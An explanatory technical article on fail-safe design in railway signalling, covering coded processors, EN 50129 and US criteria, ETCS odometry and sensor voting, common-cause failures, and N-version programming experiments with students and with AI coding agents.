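The first SSI went into service at Dingwall, Scotland, in 1984, and by 2025 there were reportedly about 600 around the world. Engineers had calculated that the equipment would run for about 2.5 years between random failures, but the long-term average has been about ten. All three modules run the same interlocking software, most of which one person wrote, so the vote doesn't protect against mistakes in it. SSI's safety therefore also depends on how well people checked the program and the data for each layout.

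### Reactive fail-safety and the vital coded processor

In reactive fail-safety, a single item performs the function and a second one checks it. One computer reads the track and points and determines whether the signal can be green. The checker examines evidence that the computer is working properly, such as test results or codes attached to its data. If the evidence is wrong or missing, the checker cuts off the permissive output.

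The safe down time has a different meaning in a reactive system. A composite system's healthy channel keeps the output safe while the fault is still undetected, but in a reactive system the faulty computer may already be sending a false permissive output, so the checker has to act before that output can do harm. NEN's edition gives the example of a computer that controls a signalling relay. If the relay takes longer than 100 milliseconds to pick up, a checker that reacts within 100 milliseconds will cut the power before the relay's contacts can close.

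*System Design Approach*, a design guide from the chip manufacturer Microchip, points out that the checker usually has more time than the main system and can therefore be less powerful. The checker can also use indirect evidence instead of repeating the whole calculation. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the European standards committee's guide to an earlier edition of EN 50129, likewise uses different chips in an example of reactive fail-safety, but identical chips in an example of composite fail-safety.

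The computer's checker may be too slow or miss certain kinds of fault. It may also stop working without anyone noticing, so EN 50129 requires a checker failure to lead to a safe state. A power fault could disable both the computer and its checker, so the two have to be independent. The checker also needs a reliable way to cut off the output, and designers often use an inherently fail-safe circuit for this.

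The vital coded processor applies reactive fail-safety to a single ordinary processor, using arithmetic codes to detect its errors. Philippe Forin described it in a 1989 conference paper and wrote about a new generation of it in a 1996 article, both cited in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010). Its applications include the SACEM train control system on line A of the Paris RER and the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro.

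The processor stores every value as a larger number that includes a check. In a simplified version, it multiplies each value by a fixed key and adds a signature, a number specific to that variable. With a key of 101, a variable with the value 7 and the signature 20 becomes 7 × 101 + 20 = 727. Another with the value 5 and the signature 33 becomes 538. The processor adds the coded numbers and gets 1,265, which is 12 × 101 + 53. The answer is 12, and the remainder of 53 is the sum of the two signatures.

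That remainder would be 53 whatever the two values were, because it depends only on which variables the processor used and what it did with them. A separate tool can therefore calculate the correct remainder for every step before the program runs. During operation, the checker only has to compare the remainders it receives with the precalculated ones, so it doesn't need data on whether any track section is occupied.

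Several kinds of error change the remainder:

- If a fault flips one bit and turns 1,265 into 1,273, the remainder becomes 61. A single flipped bit always changes a number by a power of two, which can never be a multiple of 101, so the check detects every such error in a coded number.
- If the processor adds the first variable to itself by mistake, it gets 1,454 and a remainder of 40.
- If it uses an old value from the previous cycle, the arithmetic so far would not show it. The code therefore also adds a cycle number to each value, so that out-of-date data changes the remainder too.

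An error goes undetected if it changes the number by an exact multiple of the key. If errors were spread evenly, about one in 101 would go undetected here. With a key close to the largest 32-bit number, about one in four billion would. A processor that fails once in 100,000 hours would then have an undetected failure rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour. Real errors need not be spread evenly, so the accuracy of such a figure depends on the analysis of the errors behind it.

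The coded processor still needs a separate device to act on the errors the code detects, and NEN's table of measures includes this condition for coded processing in general. In Forin's design, an inherently fail-safe controller checks the stream of signatures and powers the outputs only while the stream is correct. If the processor freezes, the stream stops and the outputs lose power.

The codes can also expose some systematic faults. If the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, selects the wrong variable, the remainder will not match the one that the separate tool calculated. But the codes only check that the processor carried out the program as written. If a programmer forgot to check one of the track sections on the route, the tool will calculate signatures for the faulty program and they will all match.

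### The US criteria

The United States has its own criteria for processor-based signalling, set out in the Federal Railroad Administration's *49 C.F.R. Appendix C to Part 236*. They support rules that, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply to safety-critical processor-based signal and train control systems. The appendix gives the purpose of the criteria as full disclosure of safety risk. The agency uses them to evaluate the analyses that railways submit in their product safety plans. These analyses should reduce the probability of failure to an acceptable level, within the limits of engineering science and cost.

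Much of the appendix is similar to EN 50129. The appendix accepts five design concepts, and a product must use at least one. Intrinsic fail-safe design corresponds to inherent fail-safety. Checked redundancy, in which identical units run identical software and must agree, is a form of composite fail-safety. Numerical assurance represents each safety condition by a large coded number and calculates permission from those numbers, so it resembles the vital coded processor. The remaining two concepts use diversity. One combines diverse operations with self-checks, and the other compares programs that independent teams wrote with different tools. The appendix also names EN 50129 among the standards that FRA accepts for safety analysis.

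The European formula and Appendix C treat double failures differently. The European formula allows a small rate of dangerous double failures, as long as the total stays within the target. Under Appendix C, if a hidden first failure could combine with a second to create a serious hazard, the system must detect the second failure and reach a known safe state before it falsely activates any equipment. This rule includes no failure rate that could justify slower detection.

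Appendix C also sets out the closed loop principle, which requires the same continuous positive proof as relay circuits. It contrasts this with a system that permits movement as long as it has detected no failure. A reactive design can behave much like such a system if its checker only raises an alarm when it finds a fault, because a failed checker would raise no alarm either. The coded processor avoids this by requiring a correct signature for every permissive output.

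EN 50129 sets its overall targets as tolerable hazard rates and safety integrity levels (SILs), while the US rules require a railway to show that a new product will not create more risk than the arrangement it replaces. This comparison is easier for an interlocking that replaces an older one than for a function that no machine has performed before.

### The 2026 edition

The May 2026 edition of EN 50129 still covers fault management in Annex B and the failure modes of hardware components in Annex C. BSI lists both annexes as normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard has to follow them. Some of the fault management rules were only guidance until the 2018 edition moved them from an informative annex into Annex B. IEC (2025) has since made the same change in IEC 62425, the international counterpart of EN 50129.

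The three techniques and the detection-time formula probably remain in the revised standard. BSI's list of significant technical changes includes nothing on Annex B. A November 2024 draft in CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) still covers detection times, pairs of independent items and retention of the safe state in the same order as the 2018 edition. The annex's headings are nearly the same, though "Influences between items" has become "Independence of items".

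The changes that BSI does list concern other parts of the standard:

- New or updated requirements and guidance cover safety qualification tests, which check a system under operational conditions.
- The material on safety-related tools has changed too. These include the software that engineers use to design and test a system, where a fault could introduce an error into the product or hide one.
- Cybersecurity has updates in two clauses. The standard recognises that an attack can affect safety, but leaves the detailed security requirements to other standards.
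- The requirements on insulation in Annex C are easier to read.
- The tables of measures against systematic and random faults have a new column for Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1. It applies to safety-related functions with a tolerable failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher.

National standards bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt the new edition. The 2018 edition can stay in use until its withdrawal in May 2029. Systems that authorities accepted before then don't necessarily have to meet the new edition, but it applies to later modifications and extensions as far as reasonably practicable.

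## How a train handles conflicting speed and position measurements

Two interlocking computers that are working correctly produce identical outputs from the same data, so any difference between them indicates a fault. Readings from speed and distance sensors, like those from the two rangefinders described earlier, can differ slightly even when neither sensor is faulty. A controller that uses these sensors therefore needs a rule for how much difference to accept, and a way to stay safe when the readings differ by an accepted amount.

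The public specifications for the European Train Control System (ETCS), the EU's standard system for supervising trains, show one way to handle conflicting speed and position measurements. An ETCS train receives a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. The on-board computer keeps checking that the train can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. To do this, it estimates the train's speed and the distance travelled from on-board sensors, a process called odometry.

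### Why the sensors diverge

The basic sensor counts the turns of a wheel, and the computer multiplies them by the wheel's circumference to calculate the distance travelled. If a wheel has worn from 920 to 910 millimetres in diameter and nobody has updated the setting, the computer overestimates the distance by about 11 metres per kilometre.

Poor grip causes larger errors. When a wheel slips under power, it turns too fast and the measured distance is too long. Sliding under braking is the dangerous case, because the wheel turns too slowly and the train is further forward than the computer calculates. If a train moves at 100 km/h for six seconds while its wheels turn as if it were moving at 60 km/h, the measured distance is about 67 metres too short.

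Manufacturers therefore add sensors that don't depend on grip. A Doppler radar under the train measures speed from the change in frequency of waves that bounce off the track bed, though snow or standing water can distort the reflection. An accelerometer measures changes in speed. The computer adds these up to get the speed, then adds up the speed over time to get the distance, so small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s², which an uncorrected gradient of 1 in 1,000 can cause, puts the distance off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

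The computer can often detect a sliding wheel by comparing the measured deceleration with what the brakes can produce. If the wheel sensor shows the train slowing three times as hard as its brakes can manage, the wheel must be sliding, and the computer can rely on the radar and accelerometer until the wheel grips the rail again.

When a wheel slides, its sensor still measures the rotation correctly. The error comes from assuming that the rotation matches the train's movement. The ERTMS Users Group, an association of railways that use ETCS, therefore treats ice, snow and leaves on the rail as normal conditions in its *Localisation Performance Requirements from use cases* (2019). A system must meet the document's targets unless a sensor has a hardware failure.

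### An interval instead of a point

Since no combination of sensors gives an exact position, ETCS keeps an estimate of where the front of the train is and a confidence interval around it. The starting point for the measurement is a group of balises, beacons fixed between the rails that send a short message to each train passing over them. UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a specification from the signalling suppliers' consortium that is also known as Subset-041, sets the accuracy. In version 4.0.0, a measured distance *s* may be wrong in either direction by at most:

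**5 m + 5% of *s***

| Measured distance from the balise group | Largest permitted error each way | Interval | Total width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km | 55 m | 945 to 1,055 m | 110 m |
| 2 km | 105 m | 1,895 to 2,105 m | 210 m |

If the train passes another balise group at 1 km, it starts measuring from there, and at 2 km the permitted error is 55 metres instead of 105. ERA's *Relocation* (2023), an entry in the official ETCS glossary, defines this change of reference, which also adjusts the distances counted from the old one. A movement authority that ended 3,000 metres from the first group now ends 2,000 metres from the second. The interval doesn't shrink to zero, because the train detects a balise's location with a small error, which the formula includes. The computer also has to allow for error in where the installers placed the balise.

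The formula is a performance requirement, and a working odometer may do better. During a malfunction, the error may exceed the formula's limit, but UNISIG still requires the equipment to calculate a safe interval, which must grow to cover the larger error. The ERTMS Users Group identifies the dangerous case as an undetected wrong location, which for ETCS means that the train is outside its calculated interval. In the earlier example, an unnoticed slide of 67 metres within the first kilometre could put the train outside the interval, which might extend only 55 metres ahead of the estimated position.

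Each supervision task then uses the part of the interval that suits its purpose.

| Task | Position that ETCS uses |
| --- | --- |
| Emergency braking before a danger point | foremost possible position of the front |
| Start of a lower speed limit | foremost possible position of the front |
| End of a lower speed limit | rearmost possible position of the rear |
| Detecting that the train has passed the end of its authority | rearmost possible position of the front or of the balise antenna |

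In the first three rows, ETCS assumes the least favourable position within the margin of error. The train slows down as if it were as far forward as it could be, and speeds up only when its last vehicle must have left the slow section. Uncertainty about position therefore makes the train brake earlier and accelerate later.

The last row uses the rearmost possible position, which favours the train. Passing the end of an authority triggers a train trip, in which ETCS applies the emergency brake, and using the foremost position would trip trains that had stopped correctly just short of the limit. Under ETCS level 1, where balises transmit the movement authority, UNISIG allows the equipment less than a second to order the brakes once the rearmost possible antenna position has passed the end of the authority. If the interval is 210 metres wide, the antenna could by then be 210 metres past that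 point. The trip is therefore a backup, and the danger point is protected mainly by the braking supervision in the first row.

A wide interval also reduces capacity. A train that has to stop before a danger point about 2 km beyond the last balise group must stop about 105 metres short by its own estimate, and could really be about 210 metres short. The ERTMS Users Group notes that trains meeting the specified accuracy don't always operate satisfactorily. For normal running it wants an error of no more than 10 metres each way below 40 km/h, and no more than the distance the train covers in one second at higher speeds. The formula limits the error to 10 metres only within 100 metres of a balise group. At 120 km/h, where a train covers 33 metres in a second, the limit stays within the target for about 570 metres. For parking and coupling, the target is 1 metre, which is less than the fixed part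 of the formula.

More balises would help, but they cost money to buy and maintain. *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025), from the EU's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, proposes using an interval around an absolute position instead of one that grows and resets. The interval's permitted width would depend on whether the train was in an area with operational constraints.

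### Linking balises to the odometer

Balises can fail, thieves can take them, and a track crew can put one back in the wrong place. A train that reacted only to the balises it read would not detect that one was missing.

ETCS uses linking to protect against missing data from balise groups, according to ERA's *Linking* (2023). The train receives data in advance about which groups lie ahead and checks that it reads each one within an "expectation window". According to ERA's *Linking information* (2023), this data includes the distance between groups, their identity and orientation, and the action to take if the train misses one.

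Suppose the next group is 1,000 metres away, with an installation tolerance of 5 metres either way. The window opens when the foremost possible position of the train's antenna reaches 995 metres, and closes when the rearmost possible position passes 1,005 metres. With the largest odometry error the formula allows, the measured distance is about 943 metres when the window opens and 1,063 metres when it closes.

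If the train reads the balise group when it has measured 1,030 metres, it accepts the group and removes the 30-metre discrepancy by measuring from the new reference. If it reads the group at 900 metres, or has read nothing by 1,063, it carries out a preset reaction. The computer can't determine whether the balise is missing or misplaced, the antenna has failed, or the odometer error is larger than its interval allows.

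railML's *tBaliseGroupLinkReaction* (2020), part of an open format for railway data, lists the three possible reactions:

- A train trip applies the emergency brake.
- The service brake, the one used for ordinary stops, slows the train less harshly. If it isn't available, the emergency brake replaces it.
- With "no reaction", the train ignores the missing group and continues.

The third option is often safe. If a group only resets the odometer, a train that misses it keeps measuring from the previous group. Its interval keeps growing, to 105 metres each way at 2 km, so the train runs more cautiously without being stopped. The same option would be wrong for a group that might transmit a new restriction, because a wider interval can't replace a missed message. ETCS also applies the service brake when a train misses two consecutive announced groups, even if both are set to "no reaction", because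 a failed antenna is then a likely explanation.

A balise group can also be present but unreadable. According to ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a set of rules for drivers and signallers, the message "Balise read error" can appear when the train misses one balise in a group, fails to decode a balise's telegram, or receives message counters that don't match. If the inconsistency makes ETCS brake without a trip, the driver tells the signaller. If no new movement authority arrives, the driver needs the signaller's permission to pass the end of the old one.

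Linking checks the odometer only at balises. Between them, the interval's reliability depends on how the computer combines its sensor readings, which the ETCS specifications leave to the manufacturer. UNISIG also lets the supplier propose how to demonstrate the odometry's accuracy. The methods below are general ones that engineers also use in aircraft and industrial plants.

### Thresholds and persistence times

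The simplest method declares a fault when two readings differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the persistence time.

The threshold should be at least as large as the difference that two healthy sensors can produce. UNISIG's accuracy requirement for speed illustrates this, although it applies to the speed that ETCS calculates, not to individual sensors. It allows an error of 2 km/h either way below 30 km/h, rising steadily to 12 km/h at 500 km/h. At 120 km/h, the allowed error is about 3.9 km/h. If two sensors were wrong by that much in opposite directions, their readings would differ by 7.8 km/h, which is below a threshold of 8 km/h.

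It would also miss a real fault of the same size. A steady error of 7.8 km/h adds up to 130 metres in a minute, more than the distance formula permits at 2 km. Designers can catch such a fault by also comparing the distances given by the two sensors.

The persistence time filters out brief disturbances. Suppose the computer compares two readings ten times a second and noise pushes the difference over the threshold in one comparison out of 1,000. Counting each of these as a fault would cause 864 false alarms a day. Requiring three in a row would reduce that to about one every three years, if the noise in each comparison were independent. Real disturbances last longer than that calculation assumes. Snow can disrupt a radar for several seconds, so the persistence time has to reflect how the sensors behave in service.

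Waiting for a disagreement to persist delays the response to a real fault. If a wheel locks at 100 km/h and its sensor reads zero, the train covers 28 metres during each second of persistence time. The computer can make the wait safer by using the more restrictive reading, which for braking supervision is the higher speed. An intermittent fault can also keep restarting a simple timer. With a persistence time of half a second, a connector that repeatedly loses contact for 0.4 seconds and recovers for 0.1 would never trigger an alarm. A counter that rises quickly during disagreement and falls slowly during agreement would catch it.

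With only two sensors, this method shows that something is wrong but not which reading to trust.

### Mid-value selection

With three sensors, the computer can sort the readings and use the middle one. Suppose a train is travelling at 99 km/h, and one of its two wheel sensors is on a sliding axle.

| Situation | Wheel sensor 1 | Wheel sensor 2 | Radar | Middle value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
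| One axle sliding | 61 km/h | 100 km/h | 98 km/h | 98 km/h |
| Both axles sliding | 61 km/h | 64 km/h | 98 km/h | 64 km/h |

In the first row, averaging the readings would give 86 km/h. The middle value stays between the two good readings however wrong the third is, and the computer can exclude a bad reading without first detecting the fault. The output therefore doesn't jump when a fault appears.

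In the second row, the two wheel sensors are wrong together and the computer selects 64 km/h. If it also used an 8 km/h threshold to find the odd one out, it would reject the radar, the only correct sensor. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the computer would underestimate the distance the train needs to stop by more than half.

Taking the middle reading still works when two of the three sensors err in opposite directions. If the true speed is 98 km/h and the sensors read 61, 98 and 130 km/h, the middle value is correct. The method fails when two sensors err in the same direction, which tends to happen on slippery rails.

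For braking supervision, a designer could instead use the highest of the three readings, which would be 98 km/h in the second row. The computer would then underestimate the speed only if all three sensors read too low. But one high reading would be enough to make the train brake, just as one report of an obstacle is enough to prevent movement when all three detectors must report "clear". A single wheel spinning under power could therefore make the train brake needlessly.

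### Interval intersection

Mid-value selection treats every reading as equally precise. Marzullo's (1990) method, presented in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, is for sensors that each report an interval, as an ETCS odometer does. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value. *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) gives the basic test. If two intervals don't overlap, at least one sensor is faulty, because the intervals of two correct sensors would both contain the true value. The intervals determine how much difference is acceptable, so no separate threshold is needed.

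The designer states the largest number of sensors, *f*, that may be faulty at once. With *n* sensors, at least *n* − *f* are then correct, and the true value must lie in all of their intervals. The computer finds every value that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals and outputs the range from the lowest to the highest.

Take three sensors that measure the distance from the last balise group, of which at most one may be faulty:

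| Sensor | Interval |
| --- | --- |
| Wheel sensor | 960 to 995 m |
| Radar | 985 to 1,030 m |
| Accelerometer | 1,020 to 1,060 m |

The computer looks for distances that lie in at least two intervals. The wheel sensor and the radar overlap from 985 to 995 metres, and the radar and the accelerometer from 1,020 to 1,030. The wheel sensor and the accelerometer don't overlap, so one of them is faulty, but the readings aren't enough to identify which, and the true distance could be in either range. Marzullo's method requires a single unbroken interval, so the output includes the gap and runs from 985 to 1,030 metres. An ETCS-style controller could use the upper end for braking and the lower end for releasing a speed limit, without identifying the faulty sensor.

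The output can jump after a tiny change in the readings. If the radar's interval ended at 1,020 metres, it would just touch the accelerometer's, and the output would run from 985 to 1,020. If it ended one metre lower, the two intervals would no longer overlap, and the upper end of the output would drop by 25 metres, to 995. *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition* presents an alternative that avoids such jumps by meeting the Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. It has the same worst-case performance as Marzullo's method.

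Neither method can protect against more faulty sensors than the designer allowed for. Suppose the train is really at 1,005 metres and two wheel sensors have both been on sliding axles:

| Sensor | Interval |
| --- | --- |
| Wheel sensor 1 | 880 to 930 m |
| Wheel sensor 2 | 890 to 940 m |
| Radar | 985 to 1,025 m |

With *f* still set to one, only the distances from 890 to 930 metres lie in two intervals. The upper end is still 75 metres short of the train's real position, and the method classes the radar as faulty because its interval overlaps with neither wheel sensor's. The result is 40 metres wide, the same as the radar's interval, so its width doesn't indicate a problem. If the two wrong intervals hadn't overlapped, no distance would have been in two intervals. This would have shown that more than one sensor was faulty, and the computer could have stopped the train.

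If *f* were two, the output would cover every distance that lies in at least one interval, from 880 to 1,025 metres. This range contains the true position, but a single badly faulty sensor could stretch such an output without limit. With five sensors and an *f* of two, every distance in the overlaps lies in at least three intervals, at least one of which comes from a correct sensor. But if the two extra sensors were also on sliding axles, four of the five could be wrong together. The next section describes accidents in which sensors did err together, and how using different kinds of sensor makes this less likely.

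## Dissimilar redundancy and the independence it needs

Two wheel sensors on sliding axles can outvote a correct radar. Two of three identical sensors can likewise outvote the correct one if a single cause disables both, as happened on an Airbus A320 in 2008.

The aircraft took off from Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November with seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew were checking its systems. Three sensors measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the flight control computers normally keep the angle below that point.

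*Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigators, gives the sequence of events. In level flight at 32,000 feet, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving and did not move again. After about an hour, the crew headed back towards Perpignan and tested the stall protection. They lost control during the test, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing everyone on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ground staff had earlier rinsed dust off the aircraft without shielding the sensors properly. Water entered at least two of them and later froze, without the crew's knowledge.

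Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue*, a security company's article about an incident on the closely related A321, describes a vote that discounts a sensor with an erroneous reading. In 2008, such a vote would have discounted the working sensor. The other two had frozen at a normal cruising angle, so all three readings probably agreed at first. As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, only the working sensor registered the change, so its reading differed from the other two. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the accident, attributes the loss of stall protection to the two blocked sensors.

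The computers could instead have acted on the highest of the three angles, as a train can brake on the highest of three speeds, but pushing an aircraft's nose down does not put it in a safe state. In the A321 incident, a sensor problem led to a descent the pilots had not commanded.

### What can differ and what stays the same

Three sensors protect against the failure of one, but a careless wash can disable several at once. In dissimilar redundancy, the channels do the same task in different ways. Making them differ in one respect removes only the common causes of failure that depend on their being alike in that respect.

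| What differs | Example | Common cause it removes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical principle | a wheel sensor and a radar | a condition that disturbs one kind of measurement, such as ice on the rail |
| Hardware | processors from two makers | a design flaw or a bad production batch in one chip |
| Algorithm | two methods of calculating the same result | a weakness in one method, such as rounding errors |
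| Software team and tools | two teams with different languages and compilers | one programmer's slip, or a faulty compiler |
| Data | two neural networks trained on separate sets of images | corrupted training examples in one set |

The last row comes from *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a French-led group of manufacturers and researchers. They consider dissimilarity difficult to ensure for machine learning, because engineers generally use machine learning for tasks that no other technique performs as well.

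Even very different channels operate in the same environment. Snow makes wheels slide and can also distort a radar's reflection, so a pairing of wheel sensor and radar that works on ice may fail in snow.

Independently written programs also share a specification. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, compared experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and identified the specification as the major cause of common faults in the early experiments. In one project with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements.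 Five of these faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, but two occurred in two programs each.

Giving each team its own specification could remove some of these faults. But the specifications might then differ slightly in what they require, and two programs that each met their own specification would disagree.

Some parts of a task can also be difficult for everyone who attempts it, whatever tools they use. Working out how much this matters requires probability theory.

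### Correlation and the beta factor

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability *p* when the system needs it. Let *r* be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Then:

**probability that both fail = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)**

The first term is the result for independent channels, and the second is the excess from failing together. If *r* is 1, the total is *p*, so the second channel adds nothing.

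| Correlation *r* | Both fail, if *p* is 1 in 100 | Both fail, if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 990,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 920 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20,000 |

Even a weak correlation dominates when failures are rare. With positive correlation, a second channel can never reduce the failure probability by more than a factor of 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.1 it makes the system at most ten times better. Improving both channels a hundredfold then improves the pair about a hundredfold too, instead of ten thousandfold. The correlation can also be slightly negative. At its lowest possible value, −*p*/(1 − *p*), the two channels never fail together. (The next section gives correlations that researchers have measured between neural networks.)

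Hardware engineers usually work with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once. If a channel fails λ times per hour, common failures occur β × λ times per hour. The rest are independent, so the detection-time formula for two computers applies to them. For two identical channels, this gives:

**double-failure rate ≈ β × λ + ((1 − β) × λ)² × (Ta + Tb)**

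Only the second term depends on how quickly the system detects a fault. Adding a third identical computer doesn't reduce the first term, because in this model a common cause makes every channel fail. When failures are rare, β and *r* are nearly equal.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist for estimating β. Engineers score points for measures such as physical separation, dissimilar technology, simple and well-tried designs, and protection from heat and moisture. The score puts β between 0.5 and 5 percent for logic such as computers, and between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and actuators.

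The two computers in the EN 50129 example each fail once in 100,000 hours, so the range for logic gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ common failures per hour. That is 50 to 500 times the tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Some of these failures would leave the signal red, so the dangerous rate would be lower.

These ranges apply to hardware. A mistake in a shared program affects every channel that runs it, so β for that mistake is 100 percent.

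### Why independently written programs fail together

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a remedy for shared software faults. Separate teams write programs to one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority result. If the programs failed independently, each additional pair of versions would make a wrong majority far less likely.

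David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 why this is too optimistic, even if the teams never communicate. They assigned each input a difficulty, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. On any single input, two independently written programs do fail independently, so the probability that both fail is the square of that input's difficulty. But difficulty varies from input to input, and the average of a set of squares is larger than the square of the average. The difference is the variance:

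**probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty**

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and half of all programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the others. A typical program then fails on 1 input in 200. Two programs fail together on 1 input in 400, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent (1 in 40,000), and the correlation between their failures is about 0.5. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second program has a one-half chance of failing too.

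Under this model, failures would be independent only if every input were equally difficult. Keeping the teams apart cannot make the inputs equally difficult, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in 1989 that difficulty also depends on how a team works. If two teams use different methods, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two patterns of difficulty coincide and which can be negative. In the example above, suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method:

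| Overlap between the two sets of hard inputs | Both programs fail on |
| --- | --- |
| complete | 1 input in 400 |
| half | 1 input in 800 |
| only what chance would produce | 1 input in 40,000 |
| none | no inputs |

A project manager can therefore force diversity by assigning different algorithms or development methods, rather than leaving the choices to separate teams. The programs could then fail together less often than independent ones would, but only if the assigned differences change which inputs are hard for each program. In a follow-up to the English, Norwegian and Finnish project, researchers switched individual faults on and off to see how often pairs of them coincided. Bishop reports that some pairs coincided far more often than they would if they were independent, and others far less. In the most negatively correlated pairs, one program's fault always produced a false 1 and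 the other's always produced a false 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong at once.

Bishop also describes how unrelated faults can cause failures at the same time. If an output is true when any one of several conditions is true, an error in one condition changes the output only when all the others are false. That situation arises at the same moments in both programs. If it arises on 1 input in 100, the resulting failures coincide about 100 times as often as they would if they were independent. Interlocking logic has the same property, since a signal can turn green only if every condition permits it. A program that wrongly reads one track section as clear produces a false green only when everything else on the route is in order.

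### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked nine students at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, evaluate 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and could consult textbooks but not each other.

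Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs. Going by the published statistics, independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

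The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them.

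Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and the researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. One objection was that students aren't professional developers, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Bishop notes that the specification combines many conditions with "or", so the masking described above may have made the task close to a worst case.

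Redundancy still helped despite the correlation. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a voted system may be less reliable than theory predicts when it assumes independent failures. Bishop reviews later experiments in which the benefit varied widely. In a NASA study of inertial guidance software, an average group of three programs failed a quarter as often as a single program. In a flight-control experiment with stricter development procedures, the average improvement was about thirteenfold.

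### The same experiment with coding agents

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. AI coding agents, which write and test software from written instructions, make extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment. The researchers gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these on a million random inputs.

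| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. This smaller ratio does not show that agents are more independent than people, because the worst program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 coincidences expected by chance. Within each language the ratio was much higher, from 17.5 for Python to 155 for Pascal. In 81 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

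Most of these programs contained the same geometric mistake. Two conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Changing the language or the agent did not remove this mistake. The models probably shared much of their training data, which the researchers list among the factors that could affect their results.

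They then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and took the majority output of each group. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The researchers describe their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

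Much of that improvement comes from outvoting the worst program. The other 47 average about 173 failures, and an average group of three does only about a quarter better than that. Of the groups, 10,296 could not fail because at least two of their members never did. In the other 7,000, two or three members had faults, and only 1,548 of those groups, or 22 percent, got through the million inputs without a wrong majority. Voting therefore protected well against an unusually poor program, but much less well against a mistake that several programs shared.

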